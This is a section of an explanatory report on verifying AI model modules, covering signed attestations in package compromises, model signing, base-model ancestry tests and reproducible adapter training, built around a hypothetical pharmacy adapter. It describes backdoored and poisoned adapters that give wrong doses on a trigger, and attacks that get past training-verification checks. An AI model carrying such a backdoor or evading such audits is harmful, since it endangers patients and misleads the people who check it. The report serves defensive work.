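In December 2024, the first two malicious releases of Ultralytics came from the project's own workflow with valid attestations. The project said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, who analysed the attack for Trail of Bits, corrected this in a reply quoted by Socket, saying that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them.

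The attestations still helped investigators distinguish two methods of attack in the same incident, which needed different repairs. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations ruled out a stolen upload token for the first two releases, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build. It had entered through a cache of files that the build reused. The later malicious releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, which pointed to an old token.

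A larger case followed on 11 May 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages, which developers use to build web applications. According to SLSA, the attacker proposed a change from outside the project, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the project's privileges. That code planted files in a shared cache. When the real release workflow next ran, it loaded those files, which read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious releases. The attestations for these releases correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and branch. The malware, a worm, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

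Some reports described these attestations as meeting SLSA's level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and level 3 requires the build service to prevent this kind of cache poisoning and access to signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the distinction is real. A level 3 service would have blocked the route through the cache but would not have corrected the misconfigured workflow, which an attacker could have used in other ways.

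Unit 42 calls the TanStack releases the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. Another case followed in July 2026, when an attacker got malicious code into the repository of AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. According to White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise*, the release pipeline signed and published the code as usual. The CyberSec Guru describes a similar abuse of a publishing workflow at a code-generation tool. Santos-Grueiro's census, which runs to September 2026, contains 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that came through the projects' own trusted publishers. If the census includes all the TanStack releases, they account for most of the 119. pnpm's setting flagged none of these versions.

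In the AsyncAPI attack, the malicious code was already in the source when the service built it, so better isolation would not have helped. SLSA's newer Source Track addresses that weakness by recording whether anyone reviewed a change and which accounts took part. In the TanStack case, both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert on releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run failed.

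### Signatures for models

OpenSSF has adapted Sigstore to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. The signer can use Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key.

Signing the whole list matters for knowledge modules because many attacks don't change the weights. If the pharmacist signed DoseHelper this way, a later change to a single tokenizer entry or one line of a chat template would make the check fail. The method works equally well for a retrieval corpus stored as files, but not for a list of links to pages that can change.

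A signature protects only the files on its list. DoseHelper's signature would cover the configuration file that names the base model, but not the base model, which needs a signature from its own publisher. The signature also stops applying when somebody merges, compresses or converts the model, because each step produces new files. Whoever did the conversion can sign the result, but the clinic then has to trust that person as well as the pharmacist.

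NVIDIA adopted the format early, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated the format into Google's Kaggle, where a prototype signs models automatically on upload. Automatic signing would remove the difficulty of getting started, which Schorlemmer and colleagues identified as the main obstacle. But if uploading a model is enough to get it signed, someone who stole the author's access token would get a signature too.

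There are no comparable figures for how many community adapters are signed or how many users verify the signatures. Unlike NVIDIA, a pharmacist sharing an adapter has no security department, so the modules with the least other evidence that they are trustworthy are probably also the least likely to be signed.

### Bills of materials and official advice

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets, so a publisher can state an adapter's base model, training data and settings in machine-readable form. If a flaw turns up in a base model, a hospital that keeps these lists can search them to find every adapter it runs on that model.

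The publisher fills in the fields, however, and signing the list proves only who made the statements. The OpenSSF format doesn't yet have standard fields for training data. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to add fields for data sources, model versions and the hardware used.

Official advice already goes beyond what most publishers do. In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advised organisations to track the origin of the data for their AI systems and to digitally sign approved versions of it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published guidance on signing models, with maturity levels for organisations to work through. The record of signing in package registries suggests that such advice will change little by itself. Hubs would probably achieve much more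 by requiring signatures or adding them by default.

### Testing whether the declared base model is right

The base model and training data listed for an adapter on a hub are normally whatever the publisher entered. *Audit Before You Merge* found mismatches among adapters returned by searches, which suggests that users can't assume even the stated base model is correct. Unlike most claims in a provenance record, though, the stated base model is fairly easy to test.

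For a merged model, the test is simple subtraction. If somebody merged a rank-16 adapter into the base matrix W₀ to get the matrix M, then

M − W₀ = BA

so the difference has at most 16 singular values that stand out above rounding errors. If the publisher named the wrong base model, the difference will have thousands. When the test succeeds, the subtraction also recovers the adapter's update, which a reviewer can then examine with the weight-based detectors. Two merged rank-16 adapters would leave up to 32 such values, so the count gives a clue to how much was merged.

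Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, but usually not by much, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain strongly correlated with those of its real base model. Two models trained separately from different random starting points have almost uncorrelated weights.

An adapter in a separate file doesn't contain the base model's weights, W₀, so subtraction can't identify the base model. The shapes of the adapter's matrices rule out many candidates. The practical way to choose among the rest is to attach the adapter to each one and see which performs best on the adapter's intended task.

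Other tests compare outputs, so they work even when a company offers a model only as a service. The tester gives the same 1,000 prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and counts how often they choose the same next word. Suppose they agree 700 times, while unrelated models of similar quality agree with the parent about 500 times. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 30, so the two models are very probably related. The result is less clear after heavy retraining, or if one model learned from the other's answers without sharing its weights.

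All of these tests are about ancestry. A poisoned adapter for Llama 3.1 8B really does belong to Llama 3.1 8B and will pass.

Training data is much harder to check. One approach is membership inference, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes as estimating whether a model trained on a particular example. The clinic could use it to test whether DoseHelper had seen a certain guideline, but not to rule out other training data, because the clinic would have to know which other examples to test. Lelle's backdoors needed only about 25 bad examples, which an attacker would have no reason to disclose.

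### Three signed adapters

Three adapters that answer questions about blood thinners could all have valid signatures, even if an honest author trained one on clean data, a malicious author built a backdoor into another, and an honest author unknowingly trained the third on data that somebody else had poisoned.

| Check | Honest author, clean data | Malicious author | Honest author, poisoned data |
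|---|---|---|---|
| Signature is valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files are unchanged since signing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declared base model is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declared training data is complete | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Dose is right when the trigger appears | Yes | No | No |

The clinic can easily run the first three checks, and all three adapters pass them. It can't easily run the last two.

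A signature ties an adapter to an identity, so once someone exposes a backdoor in the adapter, users can find and remove everything else that identity has signed. This prospect would deter a hospital or a well-known researcher from signing a malicious adapter, but would hardly deter someone using a new email account. The signature is therefore most useful to a clinic that already has a reason to trust the signer, such as a professional registration or years of good work under the same name.

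A malicious author who writes a provenance record by hand can leave the bad training examples out of it. If a trusted service ran the training and recorded the hashes of all the inputs, the author could not omit them. The author could still hide 25 bad examples among 10,000 good ones and hope that nobody reads the dataset closely, but the record would at least direct a reviewer to the right data.

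Provenance records help most when an honest author has unknowingly used poisoned data. Suppose a researcher discovers planted examples in a public medical dataset that 40 adapters were trained on. If all 40 records include the dataset's hash, a search finds every affected adapter in minutes, and their authors can retrain on a clean copy. If only four do, the other 36 stay in use until someone checks each one. Recording only the dataset's name would help less, because some of the 40 may have used a version from before the poisoning.

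## Reproducible builds and whether training can be repeated

A reproducible build lets an outsider check a provenance record instead of trusting whoever wrote it. For an adapter, this check requires repeating the training run exactly, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee.

### How Debian checks its packages

Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, made this check compulsory in May 2026. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution's software now keeps a new package out of the next version if a rebuild produces different bytes. The software also blocks updates to existing packages that used to pass but no longer do. The Machine Herald's *Debian Starts Blocking Non-Reproducible Packages From Testing* (2026), an AI-written news article, reports a 98.29% pass rate for packages that are the same on every kind of processor, which excludes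 programs compiled for one kind.

Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that has led this work, reports that a separate server tries to rebuild Debian's official packages. The project has also publicised a demonstration of a Debian system that installs only reproducible packages.

Many of the differences that developers had to remove did not affect what the program does. Some build tools wrote the current time into the file, so two builds a second apart had different hashes. Others packed files in whatever order the disk listed them, which varies between computers. Developers fixed these problems by using a set date, usually that of the last change to the source, and by sorting the files.

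If several unconnected people rebuild a package and get the official hash, the package almost certainly came from the stated source, because an attacker would have had to tamper with all their computers in the same way. Rebuilding from the public source would have exposed the first malicious Ultralytics release, because the attacker inserted the cryptocurrency miner during the build.

A reproducible build would not necessarily have exposed the XZ backdoor. The altered build script was in the release files, so anyone who rebuilt the package from those files would have reproduced the backdoor and got a matching hash. They could have found the altered script by comparing the release files with the public source.

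### Why two training runs differ

A computer stores an ordinary 32-bit number with 24 binary digits of precision. The number 100,000,001 needs 27, so the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training involves an enormous number of sums, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small units and adds up the partial results. Another model of GPU has a different number of units, so it splits the sum differently. Some operations add the partial results in whatever order they arrive, so even the same GPU can give different answers to the same sum.

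*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA GPUs multiply the same two lists of four numbers. The right answer is 0.002. An A100 gives 0.0020 and an L40S gives 0.

Such errors are usually tiny, but they carry over and can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps separately on an AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With the vendors' ordinary software, the training loss (a measure of the model's error) typically differed by 0.75% between the two, and by 13% at one step. They used a 4-bit number format that is unusually sensitive to these errors, so training runs for most adapters would probably diverge more slowly.

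Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data and to set an adapter's starting weights. Programmers normally fix the random sequence with a starting number called a seed. But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same seed gives different random numbers on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which the model sees its training examples. A recipe that lists only the data, settings and seed is therefore incomplete.

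### Repeating a run on the same machine

Repeating a run on identical hardware is fairly easy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA training with a fixed seed did not give identical results by default. The results were identical when the researchers switched on the software's deterministic mode, which uses only operations that always add numbers in the same order. At the small scale of that study, the mode had no downside.

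Other estimates of the slowdown vary. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) cites 20% to 30% extra time for the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common training library, and reports getting the same effect with about 1% extra time by replacing a single operation. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for NVIDIA's own deterministic training software.

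Publishers have to choose deterministic mode before they train. If the pharmacist trained DoseHelper with the default settings, retraining it in deterministic mode would produce weights different from both the original and those from an ordinary rerun. Even in deterministic mode, training on the pharmacist's GPU may not produce the same weights as training on the clinic's.

### Accepting a near match

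One response is to accept a repeated training run whose result is close enough to the original. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used in between. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the weights the trainer saved.

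The allowance for honest differences also makes it easier for a dishonest trainer to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite three studies in which researchers forged such proofs or showed that the check fails. Storage is also a problem, because they calculate that saving the weights of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, takes 2.78 gigabytes per step.

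*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, which prevents them from trying many seeds and keeping the run that suits them. The verifier also tests whether the model did unusually well on examples it had just seen, since models tend to overfit recent data temporarily. In the paper's experiments, the procedures detected every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

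A later attack got past a version of the overfitting check. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) pushed a model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen inputs and succeeded on 86% of them, the same rate as in their test on a Qwen model with no check. They chose inputs on which the model was already close to undecided, and they tested a simplified version of the check without the committed seed. The result still makes sense, because checking whether a model saw the declared data reveals little about what else influenced it.

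Su and colleagues propose first measuring how much honest training runs differ across hardware. They ran the same training on ten GPU models and recorded the differences in their gradients, which determine how each weight changes at the next step. An auditor then repeats random stretches of the real run and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the measured range plus a margin. None of the tested attacks succeeded, and the system added 14.3% overhead to training. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. The worst rate was 1.1%, when the researchers reused a range measured on different data.

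This approach suits a company that pays someone else to train a model, because the trainer puts down a deposit and loses it if the work fails an audit. A pharmacist who gives an adapter away has no deposit to lose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit for companies that keep their weights secret. The audit repeats sampled parts of the run inside protected hardware and allows for small numerical differences.

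### Matching every bit on different hardware

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make the auditor's results match the trainer's exactly. Both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The hardware affects only the last few digits, so rounding normally removes the difference. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round it up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

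With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image classifier. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones, so it has to store far more. For GPT-2, the stored records came to about 20 megabytes per step. If DoseHelper had 10,000 training examples and used eight per step, one pass through the data would take 1,250 steps and produce about 25 gigabytes of records, for an adapter of a few megabytes.

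If the final hashes don't match, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 saved points, they need about ten comparisons to find where the runs diverged.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, which gives up some of the speed of parallel hardware. Training a LoRA adapter this way for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer on one A100, so a two-hour job would take about four and a half hours.

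Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of the same software to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They work for Gensyn, which developed the software and has a commercial interest in this kind of checking because it is building a network of untrusted computers for training models. Other fully open projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish their weights, data and recipe, but anyone who follows the recipe gets slightly different weights. With OPEN-1B, a volunteer can repeat any single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash.

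Training OPEN-1B this way cost about five times as much as with well-optimised ordinary software. Partly for that reason, it was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and performs worse.

The published figures imply a run of roughly 85,000 steps, which would take one of the original GPUs more than two years. Gensyn therefore relies on many volunteers to check different steps. A dishonest trainer could replace the weights once, between two steps, and only one step would fail the check. Volunteers who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of finding that step.

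Rhyner and colleagues achieved an exact match with less overhead by avoiding rounding. The order of addition doesn't affect a sum if every partial result fits in the available digits, as it usually does with 4-bit numbers. Their software checks for this as it runs and recalculates the exceptions exactly. The 200-step Qwen run then gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and identical results when they changed the number of GPUs partway through. The method took 12% to 61% more time with large batches of text and up to 77% more with smaller ones.

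The table compares these results, counting the resources used by ordinary training as 1. Each team had its own baseline, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Work | What the researchers trained | How closely results match on different hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 (fine-tuning) and an image classifier | Exactly, on three NVIDIA GPUs | 1.2 to 1.4 |
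| Arun and colleagues, 2025 | Adapter for Llama 8B | Designed to match exactly; no comparison reported for the adapter | 2.3 |
| Su and colleagues, 2026 | Parts of language and image models, including adapters | Within a measured range, on ten GPUs | 1.14 |
| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | Complete model, 1.6 billion parameters | Designed to match exactly on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 5 |
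| Rhyner and colleagues, 2026 | Complete model, 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | Exactly, on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1 to 1.8 |

Badash and colleagues are working on a method that would require nothing extra from the trainer. Their program makes an ordinary processor imitate a particular NVIDIA GPU, including its rounding, and it reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly. Matrix multiplication is the largest part of training but not all of it, and they haven't yet shown that the program can reproduce a complete training run.

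### Whether anyone has rebuilt an adapter

Nobody seems to have published a case of a LoRA adapter being trained on one machine and then rebuilt from the data, bit for bit, on a different kind of machine. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports exact repeats of LoRA training, but only on one setup. Srivastava and colleagues matched a fine-tuned model on three GPUs, but they retrained all its weights instead of adding an adapter.

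*Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes a test in which a second GPU rebuilds an adapter from the recorded gradients of each step. A match would show that the second GPU applied the recorded gradients correctly, but not that those gradients came from the stated data.

The gap probably reflects a lack of demand more than a technical barrier. Rhyner and colleagues' run was harder than training a typical adapter because it changed all eight billion weights. Adapter training uses the same operations but changes far fewer numbers.

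Adapters are also the kind of trained module that outsiders are most likely to rebuild. An auditor with one GPU could repeat every step of DoseHelper's training in an evening, so a dishonest trainer couldn't count on one bad step going unchecked. The publisher would have to release the examples in their exact order, the training script, the software versions, the seed and the exact version of the base model. For many adapters, the data would be the hardest of these to release. If DoseHelper had been trained on patient records, for example, the pharmacist couldn't publish them.

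Cryptography could in principle get around this. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both describe zero-knowledge proofs for adapters, which would show that an adapter came from a dataset with a certain hash without revealing the dataset. Arun and colleagues estimate that proofs of this general kind take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation being proved. Because the dataset would stay hidden, outsiders also couldn't search it for bad examples.

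### What a perfect rebuild would prove

If the clinic rebuilt DoseHelper and got the same hash, it would know the adapter came from the stated data and recipe. That would rule out several attacks that researchers have tested. If an attacker had merged a backdoor into the finished adapter, or uploaded an altered copy from a stolen account, the hash of the published file wouldn't match the hash of the clinic's rebuild.

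The match would not show the clinic whether the data was sound. If the data contained the 25 or so bad examples that Lelle's backdoors needed, the rebuilt adapter would have the same backdoor, whether a stranger or the publisher had put them there. The XZ rebuild has the same weakness, but a comparison with the public source would have revealed the change, while DoseHelper's training data has no cleaner version to compare it with.

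A rebuild makes the remaining problem easier because people can read training examples but not weights. Suppose 25 of DoseHelper's 10,000 examples are bad. A pharmacist who reads 500 of them at random has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one. By comparison, if one question in 100,000 contains the trigger, testing the finished adapter on 1,000 questions has only about a 1% chance of including it. The pharmacist still has to notice that the example is wrong, which is easier with a false dose limit than with a subtly biased recommendation.

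The clinic may not need an exact match. If it has the data and the recipe, it can train its own copy and use that instead of the published file. Small numerical differences wouldn't matter if the new copy passed the clinic's tests, and the copy wouldn't contain any backdoor that someone had added after the original training. Exact rebuilding is more useful to people who can't retrain, because they can rely on a stranger's report that the hashes match, but someone has to rebuild the module first. Debian has a server that rebuilds its packages, and no model hub seems to offer an equivalent for adapters.

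### Rebuilding a retrieval index

A retrieval index is much easier to check than a trained module, because building one involves no training. If the index matches words, it doesn't need an embedding model either, so rebuilding it exactly is an ordinary software problem of the kind Debian has already solved.

If the index uses vectors, they may differ slightly between machines. Even the number of texts a model processes at once can affect its output. Rhyner and colleagues used ordinary 16-bit numbers and deterministic mode to ask a Qwen model 32 questions, first one at a time and then in groups of four. Three of the answers changed.

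Small differences do less harm in an index than in training, because each vector is computed directly from its own passage and no later step builds on it. The clinic can recompute every vector and accept deviations below a small limit. An attacker who stayed within that limit could only reorder passages that were almost tied in the ranking. The check would reveal a larger change, such as giving a planted passage a false vector so that it ranks first for every question about blood thinners.

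The index that speeds up the search can also differ between builds, since some methods make random choices or add vectors in parallel. The builder can fix the random seed and add the vectors one at a time, or leave the index out. A clinic with a few thousand passages can do without the index and compare each question with every passage.

Publishers could avoid most of this by sharing only the documents and their hashes. Each user would then build an index from files they had checked, instead of having to trust a finished one.
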